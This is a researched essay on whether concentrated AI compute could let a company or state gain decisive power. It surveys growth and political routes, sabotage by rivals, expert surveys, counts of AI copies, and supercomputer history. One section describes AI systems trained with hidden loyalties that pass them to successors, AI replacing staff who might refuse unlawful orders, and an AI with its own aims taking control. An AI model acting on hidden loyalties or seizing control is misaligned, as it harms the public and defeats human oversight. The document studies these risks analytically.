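A company that makes all its own progress can build up a larger stock of ideas as its research accelerates, so it can keep its lead in time. But if it gets nine tenths of its ideas from public research, its rivals get those too, and its lead in time shrinks. Some proponents now accept this correction but think a decisive lead remains possible if one company does a large share of the important research itself. They suggest that 30 percent would be enough, but they don't derive that figure.

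Rivals can also steal ideas. But secrecy might still last long enough to matter if AI speeds up research more than it speeds up spying. Even with spies inside the American atomic bomb project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did.

### Whether a company could do it

The same forecasters disagree about whether a company, or only a state, could gain a decisive lead this way. A company that keeps its best AI to itself gives up revenue, while rivals that sell theirs can spend the proceeds on more chips. In a fast-growing economy, investors able to fund the leader this year might not have enough money to do so three years later. To have more compute than everyone else combined, a company would need to account for a large share of world spending on compute.

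A company can avoid part of this problem by selling access to an AI system without revealing how it works, as Google has long done with its search engine. A government can go further and tax the whole economy to fund a secret project, so the project's budget grows with the economy it is meant to outpace.

A project that spends $1 billion a year accounts for roughly one part in 100,000 of the world's output and would have to double about 17 times to match the total. A country with a quarter of world output would have to double twice. A lead in growth that would be decisive for the country might therefore leave the project with very little power.

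People who think a company could do it reply that small groups have taken control of much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men and within a few years ruled the remains of the Aztec empire, though he also had tens of thousands of local allies and arrived shortly before a smallpox epidemic. A company that followed his example would try to gain influence over its home country's government, which commands the army, rather than fight the army itself.

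### AI in place of people who might refuse

Even dictators need soldiers to put down revolts and officials to run the state, and any of these people may refuse an order, resign or join the opposition. The political route removes this check in stages. AI first becomes able to do these jobs. Governments then give it the jobs, perhaps to save money or to keep up with other states. Finally, someone gains the power to direct the AI systems unlawfully, and the people who might have refused no longer hold those jobs.

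A coup is less likely to be exposed if it needs fewer people. If each person it needs has a 2 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others, the chance that nobody does is 13 percent with 100 conspirators (0.98¹⁰⁰) and 90 percent with five. In reality, people's decisions to talk or resist aren't independent. One refusal can encourage others, which makes a large conspiracy even harder to control.

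On this subject, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* refers its readers to the work of Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), who distinguish three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or a general could openly have AI systems built to obey one person instead of an institution or the law. This is easiest for someone who already has authority over the systems.
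- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone involved in making an AI system could train it to serve them secretly while it appeared to serve its official users. If that system later helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have the use of AI far more capable than anything available to others, and could use it to plan, hack or design weapons.

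Each case requires a different amount of compute. A single employee who owns no chips could give a system a hidden loyalty, provided that many organisations later adopt the system. Exclusive access is closer to hoarding scarce AI, but the group would need only enough compute for the tasks that matter to its plan. Loyalty to one leader matters most after a state has automated its army and administration, which could take a great deal of compute and many machines.

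*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also considers a company that builds an automated army from scratch. This could happen quickly if robots were already building factories and more robots. Otherwise, the company would have to order parts, hire staff and test weapons, and its government would have time to notice.

Automation doesn't have to make a coup easier. Developers could build military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and a well-designed system might refuse more reliably than a frightened soldier. The outcome depends on who controls the training and whether outsiders can verify the result. A group that used AI to seize power would also have to trust the AI. With few people left to check its work, a system with aims of its own might take control instead.

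Once in power, the group could use AI to stay there. AI could search vast amounts of surveillance data for opponents, and might be able to detect lies. Human supporters can change their minds, and a new generation may want something else, but the group could keep a copy of an obedient AI model and use it to replace any later version that behaved differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares such a copy to the constitutions and scriptures that have preserved institutions for centuries, except that the copy could also carry out the institution's work.

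The political route therefore requires a much smaller lead than the growth route. If a group seized one country, the people living there might have no way to remove that group from power, even though it would not have gained a decisive strategic advantage over the world.

### Sabotage by rivals

A state that expected a rival to gain overwhelming power would have a strong reason to stop it in time. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states would sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI, first with cyberattacks on training and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

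Hendrycks and his co-authors, who make this objection, accept much of the argument they oppose. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs (in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues). They would have less reason to expect anyone to risk a war over a lead if they didn't think it could be that valuable. They deny only that other states would let the leader get that far.

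Whether rivals could prevent it depends partly on how early they would notice. In the example with output of 1/(T − t), the leader is only 10 percent ahead ten months before T, which a foreign intelligence agency could easily miss. The lead reaches a factor of two one month before T. A rival would then have only weeks to recognise what was happening, find the right data centres and decide to attack them. If progress were slower, it would have much more time.

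Governments may also make worse decisions when they have to hurry. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations during the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses his remark to illustrate the danger of faster technological change. A state that feared falling behind might attack a project that posed no threat, or wait until an attack could no longer help.

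The leader could reduce the danger by spreading its chips over many sites, hiding its progress or threatening to retaliate. Each precaution has a drawback. Training across distant sites is harder to organise, for example, and large data centres are difficult to hide because of their size and electricity use. Aschenbrenner thinks rivals may attempt sabotage as a last resort, so he suggests that the United States offer them a deal once its victory is clear. The United States would share the benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits on their own AI. To accept, rivals would have to believe the United States would still keep its promise once it no longer needed their consent.

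Foreign sabotage also offers little protection against a domestic coup. Other states might not care who controls the government, or might learn of the coup only after it had succeeded. If the group that seized power had nuclear weapons, other states might decide that trying to remove it was too dangerous.

### Capability and deployment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that a sudden improvement in AI would bring a sudden increase in power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between developing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products throughout society. Each stage can take years. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Similarly, a company with a superior AI system would have to connect it to machines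 and organisations before doing much with it.

This argument is strongest against the growth route. A design for a better missile interceptor doesn't stop any missiles until factories have produced the interceptors and soldiers or machines have learned to use them. Even proponents of rapid growth expect some fields to lag. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says that progress will be slower in fields such as drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. It also gives the example of coronavirus vaccine approval in the United States, where a key meeting took place almost a month after the trial results came out, despite enormous pressure to move quickly.

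One reply is that the leader wouldn't have to wait for everyone else to adopt its AI. A company can use a new model for its own research on the day training ends, and a government can use one for hacking without rebuilding its factories. The rule for allocating scarce compute supports this reply, since an owner who wanted power would choose the few uses that brought it soonest. However, these uses may not be enough for an attacker who wants to rule. Stealing documents and disabling networks can weaken a government, but someone still has to take over its work.

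Competition may also shorten the delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if one country waived its building rules and let automated industry grow as fast as possible, it would soon have most of the world's industry. Other countries would then be under pressure to do the same. This reply assumes that AI and robots could run such an industry, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt will happen quickly.

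Slow institutions can also help the leader. If technology advanced ten times as fast but people didn't speed up, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says, it would be like going through the last century's technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts and parliaments would face more decisions and have less time for each. So the delays that kept a leader from using its AI throughout the economy might also keep others from responding to the uses it had already found.

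### Whether others can correct the outcome

Even if one actor gained enormous power, others might be able to take some of it back. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide the path to a catastrophe into stages, from the first failure to its spread and the loss of any chance of recovery, and ask for separate evidence at each stage. Evidence that AI could cause severe harm at one stage doesn't establish that the harm would become permanent.

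One path Sienicki and Sienicki consider begins when people hand over important decisions to AI. Human influence may then decline, but they call the result permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to restore that influence. Before that point, people may still have the right to overrule the AI, other systems to use instead, or institutions that can change the arrangement.

The same reasoning applies to a company that owns most of the world's compute. A court could order its break-up, a parliament could nationalise its data centres, or suppliers could stop servicing its machines. To show that the company's power was decisive, one would have to explain why each of these measures had failed or become impossible, and a large market share alone does not explain that.

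Sienicki and Sienicki express the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them:

gap = capability of AI − capacity to control it

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens. A widening gap may still be safe if control was more than adequate to begin with, and a constant gap may already be dangerous. Nobody has a common unit for measuring capability and control, so the formula can't be used to predict when control would fail.

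One reply to this objection is that some methods of correction depend on other people's cooperation, and AI may weaken several of them at once. According to an analysis cited in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), power is widely distributed today because economies and states need human labour, thought and consent. Workers can strike and customers can buy elsewhere. Voters can remove a government, but they rely on officials to carry out the result. If AI did most of the work, strikes would cost employers little, and whoever controlled an automated administration could have it ignore an election. These methods would still formally exist, so people might not discover that they had stopped working until they tried to use them.

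### One ruler or many

In a 2026 debate, writers on AI risk disagreed about whether it would be worse for one person to command a superintelligent AI that reliably obeys instructions or for everyone to have one. The answer affects what people should do about concentrated compute, because spreading chips widely would reduce the first danger but might increase the second.

The case against giving everyone this computing power is that a single person might use it to build a weapon capable of killing millions. Unless defence were stronger than attack in every field, including biology and computer security, the world's safety would depend on the restraint of every small group with access. A single ruler could at least prevent others from building such weapons.

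Advocates of wider distribution reply that defences improve along with weapons. Someone powerful enough to threaten the world of 2026 might be unable to threaten a later world in which many others had strong AI. These advocates consider rule by one person or a small elite a more certain danger than a future superweapon, because people with great power over others have often mistreated them. Neither side can measure the balance between attack and defence for technologies that don't yet exist.

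They also disagree about how an all-powerful ruler would behave. One view is that most people feel more goodwill than cruelty towards others, so a ruler who no longer feared being overthrown might make everyone's life better, since this would require almost no personal sacrifice. But even people who hold this view think that malevolent people are overrepresented in powerful positions.

Critics add that comfort might make a ruler complacent. People often reconsider their values because something in their lives goes wrong, and a ruler with superintelligent help could avoid almost all such experiences. The AI's advice might also lead the ruler towards generosity, a religion or an ideology the AI had invented, depending on how its makers had trained it.

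The two main participants ended up closer together than they started. They agreed it would be best to avoid both arrangements, either by not building superintelligence or by building it to care about everyone's interests instead of simply obeying. One commenter preferred to extend the current system, in which companies sell broad access to AI but restrict dangerous uses. That would leave the companies as gatekeepers, so the commenter wanted the restrictions set more democratically and the systems made harder for any company, hacker or head of state to seize.

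### What experts expect

Saeri and colleagues came closest to measuring expert opinion. They asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then change their answers. The survey ran in three rounds, one a month from September to November 2025, and 214 participants completed all three.

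One of the 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less measurable damage on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy around the world.

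| Result for centralised power | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm if current practices continue | 18.0 percent (95 percent interval 12.1–24.8) |
| Chance with practical, cost-effective countermeasures | 11 percent |
| Experts who named it among their top three concerns | 23.5 percent |

Centralised power ranked fourth of the 24 risks by severity and second among the experts' top concerns, behind weapons and cyberattacks. The experts thought countermeasures would help less here than against some other risks, such as competition between AI developers or states, where they expected countermeasures to reduce the chance of catastrophe from about 17 to 7 percent. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their advantage hard to reverse by technical means.

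The 18 percent is not an estimate of the chance that someone will gain decisive power, because the question combined the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of benefits. A $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic even if nobody had gained such power. Participants may also have had quite different events in mind. The interval shows the uncertainty about the group's average, and individual experts disagreed more widely.

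The choice of participants may have raised the estimates. Saeri and colleagues looked for specialists in AI risk, who may worry about it more than other AI experts do, and some participants nominated themselves. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records did. About 79 percent of the sample came from Europe or North America. Centralised power was also one of the risks on which participants disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, which Saeri and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of past cases to base an estimate on.

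The experts also agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to centralised power. They placed most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks as a whole on governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI, and less on the companies that provide computing power and data. They considered those companies the least vulnerable group in most cases.

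## How much work a stock of chips can do

The two arguments about scarce AI depend on how many AI workers a large company could run at once, which anyone can roughly calculate. If it could run only a few hundred, it would have to choose their tasks carefully. If it could run hundreds of millions, it could give them ordinary work as well, and scarcity would no longer protect anyone's job. Between these extremes, it might have far too few AI workers to replace a country's workforce but more than the total number of AI researchers in the world.

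The hardware that trained a current AI model can run many copies of it, whereas Moravec treated one supercomputer as one artificial person. Training passes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) through the model, and a finished copy handles only a tiny fraction of that in a year of work.

### Counting the copies

The number of copies that can run at the same time is

copies = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation ÷ operations per second per copy

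Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful calculation. It is often low because the processors wait for data from memory. Each copy needs a number of operations per second equal to the operations per token times the tokens it produces each second. A model needs about two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each weight it uses to produce that token.

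As an illustration, take the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Suppose OpenAI stopped everything else and used them only to run one model. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second at 10 percent utilisation. The model has a trillion active parameters, so it needs 2 × 10¹² operations per token, and each copy produces 100 tokens a second:

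copies = (1.7 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 10¹² × 100) = 850,000

The American workforce has roughly 170 million people, so 850,000 copies would equal half of one percent of it. But an intelligence agency with 20,000 employees would have about 42 copies for each employee. If every task took 100 times as much compute, perhaps because the model had to try many solutions and check each one, the same chips could run only 8,500 copies, less than half the size of the agency's staff.

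The real values could be quite different. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes a utilisation of 5 to 30 percent and estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. It also estimates that about 44 percent of OpenAI's compute goes to running models. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Copies |
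|---|---|
| None | 850,000 |
| Utilisation of 5 percent | 425,000 |
| Utilisation of 30 percent | 2.6 million |
| 600 billion operations per token | 2.8 million |
| 100 billion operations per token | 17 million |
| Only 44 percent of the chips run the model | 374,000 |
| Each task needs 100 times the compute | 8,500 |

A copy can also do a different amount of work from a person. At 100 tokens a second, a copy running nonstop produces 8.6 million tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. By that measure, one copy does the work of 36 people. But AI models often need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, one copy would do the work of one to eleven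 people, and 850,000 copies would do the work of 0.9 to 9 million.

Epoch AI combined both methods for GPT-5 and estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks the model could already do, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the available compute by an estimate of what a human brain uses, which is closer to Moravec's method, gives only about 100,000.

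Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but a tiny fraction of the world's working population. Epoch AI doubts that that many digital workers could cause explosive economic growth, even if each could fully replace a person. But the companies building the most capable AI models have only about 10,000 employees between them, and the low end of Epoch AI's interval is 40 times that. A company could therefore have too few AI workers to change most workplaces but enough for an enormous research staff.

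### Karnofsky's estimate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, arrived at a much larger number. He estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that created it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The calculation divides the cost of training by the cost of running:

copies for one year = operations used in training ÷ (operations per second per copy × 31.5 million seconds)

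The result is 300 million only if training takes about 10¹⁶ times as many operations as one copy uses in a second. That ratio is uncertain because nobody knows how much compute human-level AI will need. Some estimates are based on the human brain, and they could be wrong by several orders of magnitude if AI algorithms are much more or less efficient than brains.

Karnofsky also assumed that the developer would have as much compute available after training as it had used for training. One reader objected that a developer might spend 99 percent of its budget on the training run, leaving about one hundredth as much for running the model and reducing the number of copies it could run from 300 million to 3 million. Karnofsky replied that investors who had funded a speculative project would probably at least match their original funding once it had succeeded. He added that as computing became cheaper,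 someone would soon have twice the compute needed for training.

His reply works better for a company that owns its chips than for one that rents them by the hour, since a renter has to pay again for every copy it runs. Buying more chips also takes time when factories have already sold their output. If human-level AI had to keep learning on the job, each copy might also use much training compute, which would further reduce the number of copies the chips could run.

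Other estimates are lower than Karnofsky's. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The same post gives an earlier estimate that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing ten words a second.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

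AI 2027 is a scenario in which a leading American company automates AI research by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many chips that company might have. He expected the world's AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. He expected the leading company to use 15 to 20 percent of that total, up from about 5 percent at the end of 2024.

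His forecast of the total has held up so far. He projected 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million by then, though some weren't yet running.

Dean is less confident about how the company would divide its compute, and describes these figures as a best guess.

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | Last quarter of 2027 |
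|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

The company would move much of its compute from customers to its own research, as the priority-task argument predicts, and would keep most of its chips for itself. But its total compute would grow so fast that customers would still get about 2 million H100-equivalents, up from about 75,000 in 2024.

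By the end of 2027, 6 percent of the company's compute would run 600,000 AI researchers, each producing 430 tokens a second. Dean's summary gives a higher figure of about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Running either number of copies would require very efficient hardware. The 600,000 copies would need about 10²¹ operations per second, the full peak speed of a million H100s at 16-bit precision. At the 10 percent utilisation used in the earlier example, those chips would run only about 58,000 copies. Dean gets his higher number by assuming specialised inference chips and 4-bit calculations, which are faster but less precise.

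The forecast also implies far fewer copies than Karnofsky's estimate. The company's early-2027 model would take 2 × 10²⁸ operations to train and 2 × 10¹³ to produce each token. If each copy produced 100 tokens a second, the compute used for training could run about 320,000 copies for a year, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's number.

In the scenario, the number of AI researchers has less effect than their ability. The researchers' total output of tokens grows less than fourfold from the first quarter of 2027 to the last, while the speed of AI progress rises from 4 to 2,000 times the normal rate. Nearly all of that increase comes from the assumption that the researchers become superintelligent. Someone who rejects this assumption could accept Dean's count of chips and still expect much slower progress.

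### Memory and speed

A company can run more copies of a model at a lower speed or fewer at a higher speed. To produce a token, chips must move the model's weights from memory to the processors. They can do this once for hundreds of copies working side by side, which saves time, but each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on.

Dean compares two ways of running a very large model on 1,000 of the inference chips he expects in 2027. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Together, the fast copies would produce about 7 percent as many tokens as the slow ones. A company answering customers' questions would want the slow copies, but a group trying to break into a computer network before anyone noticed might accept the lower output in exchange for speed.

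Long tasks also reduce the number of copies a stock of chips can run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how fast Nvidia's Blackwell chips could run a model like Kimi K2.6, a capable open model from China, and adjusted the calculation to match 111 tests on real hardware. Blackwell chips make up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Worldwide output per second |
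|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion tokens |
| 25,000 | 6 billion tokens |
| 128,000 | 500 million tokens |

The same chips produce one-fortieth as much output when the model works with a context of 128,000 tokens instead of 8,000. An AI worker on a long software project needs a lot of code in its context, so an estimate based only on how many operations the chips can perform can overstate how many such workers they can run.

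A newer estimate is based on memory instead. In an October 2026 study summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li found that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open models. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. If one company had the 15 to 20 percent of the total that Dean expects, and used its chips for nothing else, it could run about 5 to 34 million agents on leading models.

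### Falling prices and rising demand

Prices also indicate how scarce AI work is. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The plunging price of thought*, also summarised in Epoch AI's overview, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year and $6 in two. The rate varies greatly with the level of performance, and other estimates from Epoch AI range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

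Cheaper tokens don't always make finished work cheaper. If the price per token falls tenfold and a new model uses 20 times as many tokens, the bill doubles. Some attempts also fail, and someone may have to check them all:

cost per completed task = (price per token × tokens per attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

If tokens cost $10 per million, an attempt uses 500,000 of them, and half of all attempts succeed, then each attempt costs $5 and each success costs $10. Having an engineer paid $60 an hour spend ten minutes checking each attempt raises the cost of a success to $30. A tenfold fall in the token price would reduce this only to $21, because $20 of it pays for the engineer's time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer, but that comparison leaves out the cost of checking.

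The cost of using the best AI may also rise while the cost of using last year's best falls. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, observes that, until recently, using the most capable model cost anyone less than a can of Coke. A student and a government could then get answers of much the same quality. Developers now get better results partly by having a model work longer on each problem. If a government can spend $100,000 on compute for a question and get a much better answer than the student, it has an advantage even when both use the same model, and rules that guarantee everyone access to the model would not remove that advantage.

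Demand may be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens from a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year. The number of tokens processed by Google and other providers has been growing about tenfold a year. Even if demand started at a tenth of supply, it would catch up in a little over two years at these rates.

Software engineers alone could use much of the supply. At Meta, 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI. If all software engineers who use AI daily used it this heavily, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. With the longest texts in Epoch AI's model, the Blackwell chips could supply only 500 million tokens a second.

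These comparisons are rough. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models, which use much less compute. More efficient models can reduce the need for large ones, but they can also create new demand by making more uses affordable. Later data point to faster growth in supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. If supply grew 4.6-fold a year, demand that began at a tenth of supply would take about three years to catch up.

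If demand outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and go mainly to the most productive uses, such as coding. Everyday users would move to smaller models that soon matched what the largest can do today. This supports the priority-task argument only for the best models available at a given time. Office workers could still face competition from cheap models while the most capable ones were used for research or defence.

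### Limits that more copies do not remove

Counting copies as workers assumes that every copy is competent. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six AI models, including the two that led its index of general capability, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. Small errors can also ruin a long job. An AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Extra copies can check the work, but copies of the same model tend to miss the same errors. But if copies could learn from their work and share what they learned, millions of them might pick up missing skills much faster than people do.

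AI researchers also need compute for experiments. Dean gives experiments almost six times as much compute as he gives the AI researchers who design them. He limits the researchers' share because they would otherwise have more ideas than they could test. A company that used all its chips to run AI researchers would have none left to train a new model.

Research can also be hard to divide among so many workers. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that this could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers, according to the summary in Epoch AI's overview. Suppose a tenth of a project must be done one step at a time, and any number of workers can share the rest. A hundred workers would finish it about nine times as fast as one, and 850,000 would finish it just under ten times as fast.

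Physical work requires machines, which have to be manufactured one by one and can't be copied like software. Billions of people do physical work, so demand for capable robots would be enormous. A company could run a million copies of an excellent AI engineer and still have to wait for a factory to build the first thousand robots they designed. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how long it takes to build factories and obtain components for robots.

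The count also leaves out the people whose consent a task may need, and that need varies greatly between tasks. A few thousand copies could search for weaknesses in foreign computer networks with the help of a handful of people. Their owner would need the cooperation of thousands of officials and employees, and the obedience of millions of residents, to govern a city.

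## What earlier holders of scarce computers did

Moravec expected rare machines to be used for urgent work because governments had used their supercomputers that way. From the 1940s to the 1990s, codebreaking agencies and nuclear weapons laboratories had many of the world's fastest computers. Their lead lasted for decades, so we can ask what power it gave them.

### Codebreakers, weapons laboratories and weather scientists

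During the Second World War, British engineers built Colossus to break messages from a German cipher machine that the Allies called Tunny. An official history by the NSA, the American agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications, calls Colossus arguably the first true computer. The scientists who designed the first atomic bombs had no comparable machine and used IBM punched-card accounting machines, according to *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (2021).

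American codebreakers got their first general-purpose computer, ATLAS, in 1950. It cost nearly $1 million, and they used it on messages Soviet spies had sent during the war. A few years later, the NSA had five computers and knew of no other organisation with more than three. In a 1950s talk reprinted by Benson (2024), an NSA speaker asked the audience to help keep this out of the newspapers. By 1968 the agency had more than 100 computers, and its equipment covered five acres.

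Some of this money bought very little. In the mid-1950s, listening posts around the world sent the NSA 37 tons of intercepted material a month. The agency spent more than $3 million on NOMAD, a machine meant to handle this material, but it failed. HARVEST, which IBM developed for the agency as a separate project, ran from 1962 to 1976 but was slower than planned and very difficult to use.

The weapons laboratories were the other main customers. A computer called MANIAC did the calculations for the first hydrogen bomb, according to the Computer History Museum's *Establishing a Pattern*. In January 1969, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California received the first CDC 7600, which cost $5.1 million. *Freon and wire* (2026) describes it as the world's fastest commercial computer until 1976. Livermore used it for almost 20 years, and the manufacturer built about 75 in total.

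In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec recalled that even the national weather service had to make do with cheaper machines. But weather researchers at the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) received the third Cray-1 in 1977, a year after Los Alamos had the first one on trial. According to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*, the centre was the manufacturer's first official customer, but according to the NSA's history, the NSA bought the first Cray-1 in 1976.

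| Machine | Holder | Cost | Operations per second | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1A | NCAR, 1977 | $8.86 million | 160 million | Climate and severe storms |
| FROSTBURG | NSA, early 1990s | $25 million | 65 billion | Advanced mathematics |
| ASCI Red | Sandia, 1996 | $55 million | 1 trillion | Nuclear weapons simulation |

Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, needed ASCI Red because the United States had stopped testing nuclear weapons in September 1992. Sandia Lab News' *Sandia’s heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing* (2024) quotes Victor Reis, who ran the weapons programme, as telling the laboratories in 1994 that they had ten years to develop good enough simulations. Otherwise, he said, they would have to go back to testing, which would probably not be an option.

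The programme's planners wanted to predict how ageing parts would affect a weapon, and whether a plane crash followed by a fuel fire could set one off. For this they needed a computer 100 times as fast as ASCI Red, ten years before the industry planned to build one. They were in a hurry partly because the only researchers who knew the weapons well enough to check the simulations were retiring, according to Route Fifty's *Nuke systems get $2.5b in race against time* (1998).

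### What power the machines brought

ASCI Red helped the United States maintain a reliable nuclear arsenal without nuclear tests. This mattered a great deal to the country's military power, but the United States already had the arsenal. A later Sandia computer, Red Storm, ran simulations for months of ways to destroy a defective satellite. President George W. Bush was briefed on the options, and in February 2008 the military hit the satellite with a single missile. The simulations improved the plan, but carrying it out also required a missile and a president with the authority to fire it.

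For many tasks, people without the fastest computers could use a smaller machine and run it for longer. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999), John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defence, said that American engineers had designed the Stealth fighter on a machine about one twentieth as fast as the laptops then coming onto the market. He also said that plenty of people were designing nuclear weapons without supercomputers.

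A fast computer could also be useless without the right data. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that simulating a nuclear explosion requires data from real tests, which the few countries that have it guard closely. A country with the data can use a supercomputer to run fewer tests and hide its progress. So the computer was most useful to states that were already nuclear powers.

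The value of computers in codebreaking is harder to judge. They let the NSA search far more messages than its staff could have read, and a government that knows its rivals' plans has an advantage in war and diplomacy. But the agency has kept most of its successes secret, and its official history covers the machines in much more detail than the results.

Signals intelligence could also give a government power over its own people. In 1975, a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that the NSA had for years secretly intercepted the communications of American citizens, including opponents of the Vietnam War. Congress was still able to investigate the agency and restrict it, and in 1978 it passed a law that required court orders for certain kinds of surveillance.

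The NSA and the laboratories still depended on the rest of the government. They needed money from Congress, and the NSA's plan for a much faster computer in the 1950s went to President Eisenhower for approval. They also needed thousands of employees, because a computer could calculate the force of an explosion but could not build the bomb or guard the building. It also could not design a better computer, so a laboratory needed engineers and manufacturers to turn its lead into a larger one.

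Advanced AI might be able to do many of these jobs and help design its own successors. The history of supercomputers therefore supports Moravec's prediction about which tasks come first, but it is weaker evidence that those tasks would leave the balance of power unchanged.

### Export limits on supercomputers

The United States also tried to stop its rivals from obtaining fast computers. This was fairly simple at first, because there were only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them. From 1949, Western governments coordinated their restrictions on trade with the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1984, the United States and Japan, by then the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their exports.

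McLoughlin and Fergusson see the poor state of Soviet-bloc technology when the bloc collapsed as evidence that CoCom's export controls had an impact. However, central planning had also held back Soviet industry, so it is hard to know how much the controls contributed.

By the 1990s, American export rules were based on a computer's speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated this figure from the machine's design instead of timing a program. From 1996, the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell to close allies without a licence, but the rules practically forbade sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. For sales to a middle group including China, Russia, India and Pakistan, exporters needed a licence if the computer exceeded a set speed.

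| Date of announcement | Limit for civilian buyers in the China and Russia tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, doubling about every 16 months. The limit for military buyers was lower, at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996 and 6,500 from the 1999 revision, until the government abolished the distinction in August 2000.

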